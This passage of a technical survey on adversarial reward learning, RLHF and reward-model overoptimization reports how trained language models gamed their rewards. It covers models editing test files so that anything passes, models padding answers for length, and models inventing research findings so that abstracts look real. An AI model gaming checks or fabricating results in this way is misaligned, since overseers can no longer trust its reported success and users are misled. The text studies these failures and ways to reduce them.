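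| Training | Multiplication | Countdown-Code | Chemical formulas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood training | 0.005 | 0.449 | 0.945 |
| Exact check | 0.938 | 0.858 | 0.679 |
| Exact check times discriminator | 0.925 | 0.854 | 0.776 |
| Discriminator as large as the generator | 0.861 | 0.718 | 0.773 |
| Larger discriminator | 0.949 (4B) | 0.878 (32B) | 0.816 (32B) |

With a large enough discriminator, RAL matched the exact check on multiplication and Countdown-Code. Its small leads are within the margin of error. Bou and colleagues also trained RAL for longer than the baselines. They reported each method's best result on the held-out problems, which favours methods whose results fluctuate.

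On chemical formulas, RAL clearly beat the exact check, probably because it gave partial credit. Even in groups whose answers were all wrong, the discriminator tended to score near misses above bad mistakes, so many more groups produced usable advantages. Likelihood training did better than either, so this task did not need a learned reward.

The phrase "from reference samples alone" in the paper's title is a slight overstatement, because some of the discriminator's prompts also helped it. The Countdown-Code prompt spells out the rules for a valid solution, and the multiplication prompt describes the references as exact products. The discriminator still had to learn to apply those rules. The chemical formula prompt contains no such hint beyond the question.

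On multiplication, the discriminator's accuracy fell towards 50% as the generator improved. GAN theory predicts this when generated and real data match, which is possible here because every problem has only one correct answer.

A discriminator can also score the reasoning itself. *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar, 2025) infers rewards for the steps of a solution from experts' written reasoning. Bou and colleagues note that this method doesn't need to check whether answers are correct, but it does need expert reasoning to compare with artificially corrupted versions. It gives more detailed feedback than one score per answer, but it can't learn from datasets that contain only final answers.

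### Adding a discriminator to a correctness check

VARL uses the discriminator to reward qualities that a correctness check misses. For example, programmers usually change as little as possible when they fix a bug. Damani and colleagues trained a 7B model on 22,000 faulty programs with human fixes. VARL raised the model's accuracy from 50% to 65% while keeping its edits about as small as the human ones. Training on the tests alone gave similar accuracy, but the model learned to rewrite programs from scratch despite instructions not to.

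The discriminator also discouraged cheating on a version of Countdown-Code with a flawed reward. The model returns a solution file and a test file, and training runs the solution against the returned test. The model can therefore get full reward by editing the test so that anything passes. Ordinary reinforcement learning led to this kind of cheating. With VARL, true accuracy rose from 20% to 60%, close to the result of training with the original test, and the model cheated in only 1% of its answers.

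A KL penalty for moving away from the starting model did not prevent the cheating. The cheating rate stayed above 96% at every penalty strength that Damani and colleagues tried. They point out that a cheating answer can reuse most of the starting model's tokens and local patterns, so it incurs little penalty. A discriminator that reads the whole answer can immediately recognise the edited test.

This protection depends on the examples. One in ten of them contained an edited test, so an ideal discriminator would have favoured cheating again once its rate fell below 10%. The final rate of 1% is lower than the theory predicts, perhaps partly because the discriminator was imperfect or the run was short. Cheating rose briefly around step 30, then fell, probably because the discriminator had learned to treat it as a sign of generated text.

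VARL's results also depend on how it combines the two rewards. Adding them worked about as well as multiplying them for bug fixing, but much worse on Countdown-Code. With addition, a cheating answer that passes the check still gets a reward of at least 1. With multiplication, its reward falls close to 0 once the discriminator detects the cheating.

### Why did the discriminator alone not improve accuracy in VARL?

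When Damani and colleagues removed the correctness check and trained on the discriminator's score alone, accuracy did not improve on bug fixing and hardly improved on Countdown-Code. This seems to contradict RAL, which matched training with exact rewards on Countdown-Code without a check, but the two experiments differed in several ways.

| Countdown-Code | VARL without the check | RAL |
|---|---|---|
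| Generator | 3B | 1.7B |
| Discriminator | 3B | 1.7B to 32B |
| Training steps | About 120 | Up to 10,000 |
| Answers sampled per step | 1,024 | 512 |
| Discriminator's view of the answer | Both files | The expression and whether the test changed |
| Examples with an edited test | 10% | None |

Discriminator size cannot be the whole explanation, because RAL reached 0.718 with a discriminator no larger than its generator, compared with 0.449 for likelihood training.

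Training length is a more likely cause. RAL's 32B discriminator overtook the exact check after about 4,000 steps, when the generator had sampled about two million answers. The VARL run sampled about 120,000. A short run may end while the discriminator still relies on superficial cues rather than correctness.

RAL's discriminator also had an easier task, because it received the rules and a single expression to check, so irrelevant differences in the rest of the files could not affect its judgments. RAL's generator came from the newer Qwen3 family, whose models already reason before answering, so it may have found correct solutions more often from the start.

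Bug fixing is harder to judge by reading. A correct fix and an incorrect one may differ by a single character, and telling them apart can require working out what the program does on many inputs. Damani and colleagues argue that the discriminator could copy the style of human edits because that style is visible in the examples, while correctness is only implicit. RARO's results fit this explanation, since its discriminator came closest to an exact check on the task whose answers were easiest to verify.

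No experiment has varied these factors one at a time, and Bou and colleagues did not test bug fixing. It is therefore unclear whether longer training would have helped VARL's discriminator on that task, or whether the task would still have been too hard for a 7B model to judge.

### Does a larger discriminator help?

Larger discriminators helped on all three of RAL's short-answer tasks. On Countdown-Code, the smaller ones stopped improving the generator or eventually made it worse, while a 14B discriminator nearly matched the exact check and a 32B one beat it. Larger discriminators also ranked generated answers better because their scores tracked the size of the generator's errors more closely.

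GAD shows the opposite pattern. Replacing the 3B student's 3B discriminator with a 7B one lowered the student's score from 48.9 to 47.8. Replacing the 7B student's 7B discriminator with a 14B one lowered the score from 50.8 to 50.5. Chi and colleagues conclude that the student and discriminator should be evenly matched.

The type of answer may explain the disagreement. When the answer is a product of two numbers, it has no stylistic cues, so a larger discriminator can improve mainly by getting better at arithmetic. A chat answer of several hundred tokens contains many small stylistic cues, and a larger discriminator can use them to become more confident without learning more about quality. RAL's rule for skipping discriminator updates also limits the advantage of extra size. For long texts, Bou and colleagues chose a very large discriminator and did not compare it with smaller ones.

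Reasoning can partly substitute for size in a discriminator. When Cai and colleagues made RARO's discriminator answer without reasoning first, accuracy on DeepMath fell from 41.3% to 35.9%, about the same as with likelihood training. RAL's discriminators never reason before they answer, so they may need more weights.

### Poems, stories and grant abstracts

Learned rewards would be most useful for open-ended writing, since no program can check whether a poem is good, but success is also hardest to measure there. RARO's 7B model learned from about 40,000 published poems. With GPT-5 as the judge, its poems beat the human originals in 25.0% of comparisons, up from 1.2% before training. Likelihood training instead raised the rate to 5.9%.

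For stories, VARL replaced the correctness check with a language model's verdict on whether a story was better than a human one. In the final evaluation by a different model, GPT-5.5, the generator's win rate against human stories rose from 2% to 22%. Training on the verdict alone gave a slightly higher win rate but much less variety. More than half of those stories had an ominous tone, compared with a tenth of the human ones. VARL's stories stayed closer to the human mix of tone, genre, pacing and other features, so here the discriminator reduced mode collapse. Training on the discriminator alone also preserved variety but barely improved the win rate.

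In RAL's most ambitious test, a generator with 32 billion weights wrote abstracts for grant proposals to the US National Institutes of Health, given only their titles. The discriminator had 235 billion weights. Evaluators then saw a real and a generated abstract and had to identify the generated one. The table shows how often they chose wrongly. Guessing would give 50%.

| Generator | Biomedical researchers | Average of five language models |
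|---|---|---|
| Before training | 44% | At most 4% |
| RAL | 55% | 35% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 37% | 1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 27% | 1% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 21% | 0% |

The improvement is much clearer with the language models than with people. The generator fooled researchers 44% of the time before training and 55% after, but the margin of error is about nine points, so the rise could partly be chance. It fooled the language models in 4% of comparisons before training and 35% after, although they were still right about two times in three.

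The generator received no research results, but its later abstracts described made-up preliminary findings, along with hypotheses and experiments based on them. A discriminator that rewards resemblance to real proposals will reward made-up findings if they look plausible, so an abstract can pass as real without being true.

The same method also taught an 8B generator which subject to write about. The generator was prompted only to write a believable research abstract, but all the references were biomedical. By the end of training, nearly all of its abstracts were biomedical. Their variety fell at first, then returned to roughly its original level.

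### Which old problems remain?

Adversarial training is now much easier to start because current generators are already fluent. Unlike most older language GANs, RAL needs no likelihood training on the reference answers.

Vanishing reward still occurs, sometimes because the discriminator becomes too weak rather than too strong, which was the usual problem in older GANs. Without reasoning, RARO's discriminator ended up declaring a tie every time, so every answer received a reward of 0.6 and the generator stopped learning. In GAD, Cui and colleagues found groups of answers with nearly equal scores throughout training.

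Oscillation is also still common. When Cai and colleagues removed RARO's store of past answers, the discriminator's reward began to swing sharply after about 300 steps, and the discriminator eventually resorted to declaring ties. Even with the store, the rewards oscillated during training on poems, although quality rose overall. In the grant experiment, the discriminator's accuracy on new abstracts and the generator's success at fooling evaluators both repeatedly fell and recovered. The discriminator's accuracy on stored abstracts stayed high, so it had not forgotten the generator's earlier patterns. Damani and colleagues write that they reduced instability in VARL "through engineering effort but did not eliminate it".

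These swings make the choice of checkpoint important. Chi et al., Cai et al. and Bou et al. all report results from the best checkpoint of a run. Identifying that checkpoint requires an independent measure of quality, such as a correctness check or a trusted judge, which may not exist for the tasks that most need a learned reward.

Training two networks also takes more compute than training one. RARO limits the extra compute by using one model for both roles. Its steps took 15% longer than those of ordinary reinforcement learning on Countdown and 32% longer on DeepMath, but it also needed more steps. RAL's best result on Countdown-Code required a discriminator about 19 times as large as the generator. The discriminator can be discarded after training, so the finished model takes no more compute to run.

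## Why did RLHF succeed where language GANs failed?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) probably succeeded because it started from much stronger generators and used a reward model that learned to compare generated texts. A KL penalty also kept the generator from drifting into nonsense. Keeping the reward fixed mattered less. RLHF also faced an easier test, since it did not have to reproduce the full variety of human text. The evidence does not separate these explanations cleanly, and *RLHF Deciphered* (Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2024) says that an understanding of why RLHF works "remains largely elusive".

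### How RLHF works

Researchers at OpenAI developed RLHF for language models in a series of papers. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, trained GPT-2 to continue stories in a chosen style and to summarise articles. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, improved the summaries. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, extended the method to requests of all kinds and called the resulting models InstructGPT. They trained these models in three steps:

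1. People wrote good answers to about 13,000 prompts, and likelihood training on these answers taught GPT-3 to follow instructions.
2. For each of 33,000 prompts, a person ranked between four and nine generated answers. A reward model learned to predict these rankings using the Bradley–Terry loss, which depends on the gap between the scores of the better and the worse answer.
3. The language model answered another set of 31,000 prompts, and PPO trained it to increase the following reward:

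$$R(y) = r(y) - \beta \log \frac{q(y)}{q_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

$r(y)$ is the reward model's score for answer $y$, $q$ is the model in training and $q_{\text{ref}}$ is a fixed copy of the model from the first step. The average of the second term is $\beta$ times the KL divergence between the two models, so the term penalises $q$ for moving away from $q_{\text{ref}}$.

People preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion weights to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. In the earlier summarisation work, people preferred the RLHF model's summaries to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a supervised model ten times as large. Correcting for the greater length of the RLHF summaries lowered such figures by about five points. GAN training does not reward a generator for producing text that people prefer to human writing, because the generator does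 best by matching human text.

### Comparing generated texts with one another

A GAN's discriminator can succeed by detecting any sign that a text was machine-generated. When a reward model compares two generated answers, both usually contain such signs, so these signs do little to predict which answer people prefer. The reward model has to learn how to rank generated answers, which is the signal needed to train the generator.

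Human disagreement also keeps the reward model from becoming too confident. In a study by Ouyang and colleagues, the people who supplied the training data agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. The reward models predicted their choices 72.4% of the time and other people's choices 69.6% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry loss, the ideal gap between two scores is the log-odds that people prefer one answer to the other. For a preference of 73% to 27%, the gap is about 1. A discriminator needs a gap of 6.9 to assign 99.9% probability to the real text in a pair.

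In the final training data of Stiennon and colleagues, about 44% of the comparisons included a human-written summary. But whether a person or a model wrote a summary was a weak cue even there, because people labelled the summaries by quality. They preferred the human-written summary to the large supervised model's only 57% of the time, so a reward model that detected only origin would have been right in just that share of those comparisons.

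The reward model learned something about meaning. The larger reward model scored an original summary above a version with the people's roles swapped 97.2% of the time. But it also learned to favor length, a shallow cue. When a person improved a summary by making it shorter, the reward model scored the improved version higher in only 62.6% of cases, while human judges preferred it in 76.4%.

Shortcuts can also come from the human judges. Ziegler and colleagues found that their summarisation models mostly copied whole sentences from the source, and that judges strongly preferred these summaries to human-written ones. The researchers suspect that some judges checked for copying as a quick way to confirm that a summary was accurate.

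### Did it help to keep the reward fixed?

A fixed reward gives the generator a stable target, which avoids the oscillations of adversarial training. But it can encourage mode collapse, as a frozen discriminator does.

Ziegler and colleagues tested whether the reward had to stay fixed. In some runs, they collected new comparisons throughout training and retrained the reward model 19 times. This made no clear difference to story continuations. In summarization, people preferred the model trained with the updated reward on 64% of Reddit posts and 65% of news articles, although differences between training runs may explain part of this preference.

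RLHF can therefore work with a changing reward, at least when the changes are infrequent. The generator produced an average of about 100,000 samples between reward model updates, whereas a GAN may update its discriminator after every batch. Each new reward model also trained on all the comparisons collected so far, which should have kept it from forgetting the generator's earlier mistakes.

Ziegler and colleagues nevertheless recommended collecting comparisons in large batches and freezing the reward model between batches. Their reasons were mostly practical, since continuous collection complicated the software and made it hard to check the quality of the human judgements.

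### What the KL penalty prevents

With the KL penalty, the best generator no longer writes only the highest-scoring text. As in the derivation of RARO, it gives each answer the probability

$$q^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z} \, q_{\text{ref}}(y) \, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to one. To see why, solve this formula for $r(y)$ and substitute the result into the objective:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim q}[r(y)] - \beta \, \text{KL}(q \,\|\, q_{\text{ref}}) = -\beta \, \text{KL}(q \,\|\, q^*) + \beta \log Z$$

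The last term does not depend on $q$, and a KL divergence is never negative, so the objective is highest when $q = q^*$.

Suppose the reference model gives a plain answer 70% of the time, a helpful one 30% of the time, and a certain string of gibberish once in a million answers. The reward model scores the plain answer 0 and the helpful one 1, but it mistakenly scores the gibberish 3. The table shows how often the best generator gives each answer.

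| Strength of the penalty | Plain | Helpful | Gibberish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 70% | 30% | 0.0001% |
| $\beta = 1$ | 46% | 54% | 0.001% |
| $\beta = 0.2$ | 1.4% | 92% | 6.7% |
| $\beta = 0.1$ | almost 0% | 0.06% | 99.9% |

A moderate penalty lets the generator learn from the reward model while limiting the damage from the reward model's mistake. If the penalty is too weak, the mistake determines almost all the output.

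Ziegler and colleagues trained a story generator without a KL penalty, against a fixed classifier that rewarded positive sentiment. In the samples they published, it continued three unrelated stories with the same gibberish, including the phrase "sound flowed instantly easily easily easily". The classifier rated the output 99.97% positive on average. An entropy bonus, which rewards variety, made the words differ somewhat, but the text still made no sense. Such a bonus is equivalent to a KL penalty whose reference model assigns every text the same probability, so it doesn't favor real language.

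The KL penalty protects much less against lost variety, because it is a reverse KL divergence. If the reference model writes two sentences equally often, dropping one raises the divergence by only $\log 2$, or 0.69, before multiplying by $\beta$. Always writing a text that the reference model produces once in a million times raises it by 13.8. The final models of Stiennon and colleagues had divergences of 14 and 18 from their starting points, and 14 is enough to narrow a million equally likely summaries to one.

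Stiennon and colleagues write that the penalty discourages the generator from collapsing to a single mode. This is true when the alternatives have equal rewards, since the best generator then keeps the reference model's proportions. But a small difference in reward can make the best generator strongly favor one alternative. Suppose the reference model writes two summaries equally often, and people prefer the first in 52.5% of comparisons. A reward model that fit these preferences exactly would score the first summary 0.1 higher. With $\beta = 0.05$, the value used for the final models, the best generator writes the first summary $e^{0.1/0.05}$, or about 7.4, times as often as the second.

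Likelihood updates on ordinary pretraining text also anchored InstructGPT. Ouyang and colleagues added them because RLHF had made the model worse at some standard language tests. The updates reduced this decline but had little effect on which answers people preferred. TextGAIL, by contrast, diverged when its generator had no human examples to train on.

### Less need for variety

RLHF could succeed despite losing some variety, because its goal was to give good answers rather than to reproduce a distribution. In their final evaluation, Stiennon and colleagues sampled at a temperature of zero, so each model always chose its most probable next token. They used this setting because it gave better summaries. A model that could write only one summary of each post would therefore not have scored lower for its lack of variety.

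Most language GANs generated sentences without a prompt, so all the variety in their output had to come from the model. Much of the variety in an RLHF model's output comes from the prompts, because even a model with only one answer per question writes different text for different questions. Later measurements showed that RLHF can reduce the variety of answers to the same prompt, but this matters less to someone who needs one good summary.

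Most language GANs would have failed even by a lower standard for variety. In Caccia and Larochelle's temperature sweep, likelihood training produced better text than GANs did at every level of variety, including the lowest. Prompts may also have helped RLHF by giving the reward model something meaningful to check, as they seem to have done for TextGAIL's discriminator.

### Were the early generators too weak?

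RLHF started from large pretrained models that could already write fluent text and respond to a prompt. Even the GPT-2 model used for RLHF in 2019 had 774 million weights, while most early language GANs used small recurrent networks trained on much less text. Policy gradients can reinforce only what a generator samples, so a stronger generator gives them more good answers to reinforce.

Likelihood training did better than adversarial training with networks of the same size, and the small size of the early systems does not explain that difference. It could explain why the GANs wrote poor text, since models of that size would not have looked impressive under any training method. On one view, the early systems were therefore too small to show whether adversarial training could work for text.

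The recent success of GAD and RAL is the best evidence that RLHF succeeded where language GANs failed because its networks were stronger. Both systems train the discriminator alongside the generator, so they lack two supposed advantages of RLHF: human comparisons of generated texts and a fixed reward. Their generators still improve, so neither advantage can be essential once the networks are strong enough.

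But besides strong generators, the new systems have pretrained discriminators, larger batches and better policy-gradient methods. TextGAIL had a pretrained generator in 2021, but it diverged without PPO. Adversarial training still tends to oscillate, so a steadier reward trained on human comparisons may explain why RLHF became practical years before these systems.

In *Fine-tuning Large Language Models with Generative Reward Modelling*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) made a small direct comparison, replacing RLHF's reward model with a discriminator trained alongside the generator. With REINFORCE and a GPT-2 generator of 124 million weights, training made the answers shorter, less meaningful and sometimes repetitive. With PPO and generators of 1.4 billion weights, they report better results than RLHF. But the comparison adds little evidence, because they tested only 30 prompts, did little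 tuning, and used a ready-made reward model for the RLHF runs.

### A reward model that starts as a discriminator

POLAR (policy discriminative learning) combines features of a GAN's discriminator and an RLHF reward model. In *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models*, Dou, Liu and colleagues (2025) first trained it to recognise whether two texts came from the same language model, using text from 184 models and training checkpoints. For each prompt, one model wrote two texts and another wrote one. POLAR learned to score the two texts from the same model higher than a pair from different models.

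POLAR then learned from human rankings which differences matter. People ranked three answers from the same model, and POLAR learned to score the second-best answer above the worst when comparing each with the best. During reinforcement learning, POLAR scored each new answer by comparing it with a reference answer to the same prompt.

The next table shows the average score of one generator, InternLM3-8B, on 20 benchmarks. The reward models in the last three rows have 7 billion weights.

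| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| None beyond the starting model | 56.5 |
| Likelihood training on the reference answers | 56.4 |
| Reward model trained only on human rankings | 59.7 |
| The same, with reference answers | 60.8 |
| POLAR, with discriminator pretraining as well | 63.2 |

Learning to tell models apart added 2.4 points to the result from human rankings and reference answers. Identifying the source of a text can teach a network something useful about quality. But POLAR's task was much broader than an ordinary discriminator's. Because POLAR had to tell so many models apart, a cue shared by all generated text was useless. The pretraining also used 3.6 trillion tokens, so part of the gain may come from more training.

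POLAR supports the view that strong networks matter, but also suggests that the choice of comparisons matters. Its discriminator training never compared human text with the output of a single generator, and human rankings ultimately determined what earned a reward.

### Is RLHF one round of a GAN?

RLHF can also be described as a GAN whose training stops after one round, before it becomes unstable. The reward model, like a discriminator, learns from the current generator's samples. It is then frozen, and the generator trains against it.

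The mathematics partly supports this description. Rearranging the formula for the best generator gives

$$r(y) = \beta \log \frac{q^*(y)}{q_{\text{ref}}(y)} + \beta \log Z$$

An ideal discriminator between outputs of $q^*$ and $q_{\text{ref}}$ has the logit $\log(q^*(y)/q_{\text{ref}}(y))$, which equals the reward up to a scaling factor and a constant. Dou and colleagues use this relation to justify treating a reward model as a discriminator between language models.

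The KL penalty can even make one round enough. Suppose an ideal discriminator compares real text, with distribution $p$, with the reference model's output, and its logit serves as the reward. With $\beta = 1$, the best generator is

$$q^*(y) = q_{\text{ref}}(y) \, \frac{p(y)}{q_{\text{ref}}(y)} = p(y)$$

If the reference model writes "It is raining" 40% of the time and "The train is late" 60% of the time, the discriminator's logits are 0.22 and −0.18. Training against these frozen scores with the penalty brings both sentences to 50%, as in the real data. Without the penalty, the generator would score highest by writing only "It is raining". A real discriminator is never this accurate, especially for texts the reference model rarely writes.

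GANs and RLHF also differ in where their labels come from. A GAN can label unlimited text without human work, because each text is already known to come from either the dataset or the generator. RLHF needs people to judge each new set of answers, and Stiennon and colleagues report that their training data took thousands of hours of human work. However, those judgements can lead a generator towards answers that people prefer to the human-written examples.

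RLHF can also run for more than one round. Ouyang and colleagues describe collecting new comparisons from the improved model, then using them to train a new reward model and a new policy. But most of their comparisons came from the supervised models, so their reward model had relatively few examples of the text that reinforcement learning later produced.

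## Does reward-model overoptimization repeat the same failures?

Reward-model overoptimization repeats some of the failures of language GANs. In both settings, generators exploit shallow cues and lose variety, and keeping them close to ordinary text limits the damage. Discriminator dominance is mostly absent, because a frozen reward model cannot learn to reject what the generator writes.

### Rising scores, falling quality

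Measuring overoptimization requires tracking true quality throughout training, and human judgements would cost too much. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion weights to label 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion weights, on 90% of these labels. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and recorded both the proxy's score and the gold score.

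They used two methods. One was PPO without a KL penalty. The other was best-of-$n$ sampling, in which the language model writes $n$ answers and the proxy picks its favourite. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the gold scores followed these curves:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The coefficients $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ between the methods, and this $\beta$ is not the strength of a KL penalty. Setting each derivative to zero shows that the gold score peaks at $d = \alpha / (2\beta)$ for best-of-$n$. For reinforcement learning, it peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$, where it equals $\beta d$.

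The table applies the reinforcement learning curve to two hypothetical reward models, both with $\alpha = 0.45$.

| KL divergence | Gold score, $\beta = 0.15$ | Gold score, $\beta = 0.135$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| 9 | 0.86 | 0.91 |
| 55 | 1.11 | 1.33 |
| 225 | 0.66 | 1.27 |
| 403 | 0 | 0.90 |

With $\beta = 0.15$, quality peaks at a divergence of 55, and the gain is gone by 403. Lowering $\beta$ by 10% moves the peak to a divergence of 106 and raises peak quality to 1.39. Larger reward models had this kind of effect in the reinforcement learning experiments, where $\beta$ fell steadily as the reward model grew while $\alpha$ hardly changed.

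Gao and colleagues chose the form of the best-of-$n$ curve using values of $n$ up to 1,000, and the curve then correctly predicted the scores for $n$ up to 60,000.

Noise in the proxy alone cannot explain the decline. Suppose the proxy's score is the sum of true quality and independent noise, both normally distributed with equal variance. Answers that the proxy scores 2 points above average are then on average 1 point better, so stronger selection still helps, though less than the proxy's score suggests. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to answers unlike those the proxy was trained on. For example, a reward model trained on comparisons that longer answers won may keep rewarding length far beyond the point where it helps.

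One published example from the experiment is the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" From 10 answers, a small proxy picked "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. From 100, it picked an answer about a tornado, which had a higher proxy score but a gold score of −0.34. From 30,000, it picked one about a pothole, which had a gold score of 0.55, higher than the sponge's. Results on a single question are noisy, and the gold model is evidently imperfect too. The experiment does not account for any gap between the gold model and what people want.

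Language models with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters reached their peak gold scores at almost the same KL divergence, so the larger model did not overoptimise more. Adding a KL penalty worked like stopping training early. It kept the model closer to its starting point but did not improve the gold score at a given divergence. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

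### More comparisons, more rounds

More preference data helps, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, modelled the true rewards of possible answers as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. A language model can beat the average only by choosing among answers that appear in the comparisons, and the best of many normal draws is not far above the average. Their limit on the gain is

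$$\text{gain} \leq \sigma \sqrt{2 \min\{K, \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

where $K$ is the allowed KL divergence, $M$ is the number of comparisons and $p$ is the share of all answers that suit a given prompt. If $K$ is large enough, raising $pM$ from a thousand to a million increases the limit by only 38%. If $K$ is much larger than the logarithm, the extra freedom cannot raise the limit, and the model risks overoptimising.

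Aouad and colleagues tested the scaling with a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model, up to 300,000 comparisons, and proxy reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. $\sqrt{\log M}$ fitted the results with an $R^2$ between 97% and 99%. They used best-of-$n$ and direct reweighting of the reference model's answers, so the test did not include PPO's instabilities.

Another option is to collect comparisons of the improved model's answers and retrain the reward model on them. Gao and colleagues' formula predicts that dividing the same distance $d$ into $k$ rounds adds $\beta d \log k$ to the gold score. At the first peak in the table, four rounds would add 1.54 to a score of 1.11. This assumes the coefficients stay constant and the distances from each round add up.

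In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of RLHF on a language model with 410 million parameters, using a gold reward model with 7 billion. After one round, the gold score fell below zero at KL divergences above about 200, but after four rounds it stayed positive. Training each reward model on all the comparisons collected so far worked better than using only the newest. The gains shrank after the third round, and some overoptimization remained in every version.

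Restarting the language model from the original supervised model in each round was the most reliable choice. When Wolf and colleagues instead continued from the previous round's model, the language model overoptimised in the second round and did not recover, and its average gold score stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth rounds. Its output had become less varied, which left later reward models little to learn from. Language GANs had the same difficulty, since a corrected discriminator cannot reward text that the generator no longer samples.

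Retraining the reward model can even make the problem worse. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, note that a language model influences its future reward model through the answers it supplies for training. Their analysis shows that the language model can settle on poor answers with high scores, and that feedback on those answers then reinforces the reward model's errors. Penalising this influence prevented the collapse in a test with a 1-billion-parameter Llama model. Wolf and colleagues may have found a different result because their gold model labelled every new pair consistently, which should expose the reward model's errors.

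Overoptimization also occurs in methods other than PPO with a separate reward model. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes the same pattern in direct preference optimization, which trains a language model directly on preference comparisons, and in methods that only select among finished answers.

### Length as an exploited cue

Length is the best-documented cue that reward models overvalue. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models with PPO on three sets of preferences: human judgements of answers to general questions (WebGPT), upvotes on technical answers (Stack) and automatically generated dialogue preferences (RLCD). To separate length from quality, they compared the rewards of answers of similar length before and after training. They also trained models with a reward based only on how close an answer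 came to a target length.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average tokens before PPO | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average tokens after PPO | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Share of reward gain left at equal length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate, learned reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate, length-only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |

For the win rates, language models compared each model's outputs with those of the model before PPO. On WebGPT, almost the entire rise in reward came from longer answers. A reward that ignored content did about as well as the learned reward on all three datasets.

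Even if the judges favoured long answers, that cannot be the full explanation. On WebGPT, picking the longest of eight ordinary samples gave answers of 141 tokens and a win rate of 48%. Training on length alone gave shorter answers, averaging 118 tokens, but a higher win rate of 56%. Without a KL penalty, the length-only model's win rate was 53%. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the penalty discouraged padding and repetition, so the model reached the target length by adding description.

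"A Long Way to Go: Investigating Length Correlations in RLHF" attributes the growth in answer length mainly to the reward models. On WebGPT, rewards had a 0.72 correlation with answer length. Balancing the training pairs by length removed the correlation, but it also lowered the reward model's accuracy from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely better than guessing. Tripling the strength of the KL penalty cut WebGPT answers from 230 to 120 tokens but made RLCD answers slightly longer.

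In language GANs, generated texts can become longer or shorter, partly because a short text gives the discriminator less evidence. Preference data favour longer answers because people often choose the fuller one. A frozen reward model keeps rewarding length, whereas a co-trained discriminator eventually learns to recognise texts that have become too long, as happened when Damani and colleagues' stories swung between long and short.

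### Does the KL penalty prevent collapse or cause it?

RLHF also tends to reduce variety. Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues reported in 2023 that models trained with RLHF produced less diverse outputs than those trained with supervised learning, although they generalised better to new kinds of prompt. Chaudhari and colleagues list low entropy among the known limitations of RLHF models. Training with rewards from an exact correctness check has a similar effect. *The Choice of Divergence* (2026) reports that it often raises first-attempt accuracy but lowers the chance of solving a problem within several attempts.

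Much of this loss follows from the objective itself, according to GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*. Dividing the best generator's probability for answer $a$ by its probability for answer $b$ gives

$$\frac{q^*(a)}{q^*(b)} = \frac{q_{\text{ref}}(a)}{q_{\text{ref}}(b)} \, e^{(r(a) - r(b))/\beta}$$

where $\beta$ is now the strength of the KL penalty. With $\beta = 0.001$ and a difference in reward of only 0.01, the better answer becomes about 22,000 times more common relative to the other. Equal rewards leave the reference model's proportions unchanged, so a correct answer that the reference model writes once for every 99 times it writes another correct answer remains just as rare, however weak the penalty.

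GX-Chen and colleagues derive a remedy from the same formula. They raise the reward of good but rare answers until the best generator would write all good answers equally often. In the 99-to-1 example with $\beta = 0.1$, the rare answer needs a bonus of $0.1 \log 99$, or about 0.46. In language and chemistry models, the change increased variety without lowering quality.

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) starts from the same optimum but concludes that collapse is impossible, because the exponential is never zero and every answer the reference model can write therefore keeps some probability. The proof is correct, but an answer that appears once in 22,000 samples is lost in practice.

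*Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) finds that variety keeps declining without a KL penalty, and that the penalty preserves some of it if the starting model is reasonably capable, but lowers training accuracy. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the loss of variety to the goal of maximising average reward, which the penalty counteracts but does not change. It proposes dividing each outcome's reward by the outcome's current probability, so that the model ends up producing outcomes in proportion to their rewards.

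Switching to forward KL does not solve the problem, even though forward KL protects variety in likelihood training. In *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026), a proof bounds the share left for all strategies except the one with the highest reward:

$$1 - q(\text{best}) \leq \frac{\beta \, (1 - q_{\text{ref}}(\text{best}))}{\Delta}$$

$\Delta$ is the best strategy's lead in reward over the runner-up. With $\Delta = 0.1$ and $\beta = 0.001$, if the reference model uses the best strategy half the time, the trained model uses all the others combined at most 0.5% of the time. Likelihood training has no competing reward, so it does not face this trade-off.

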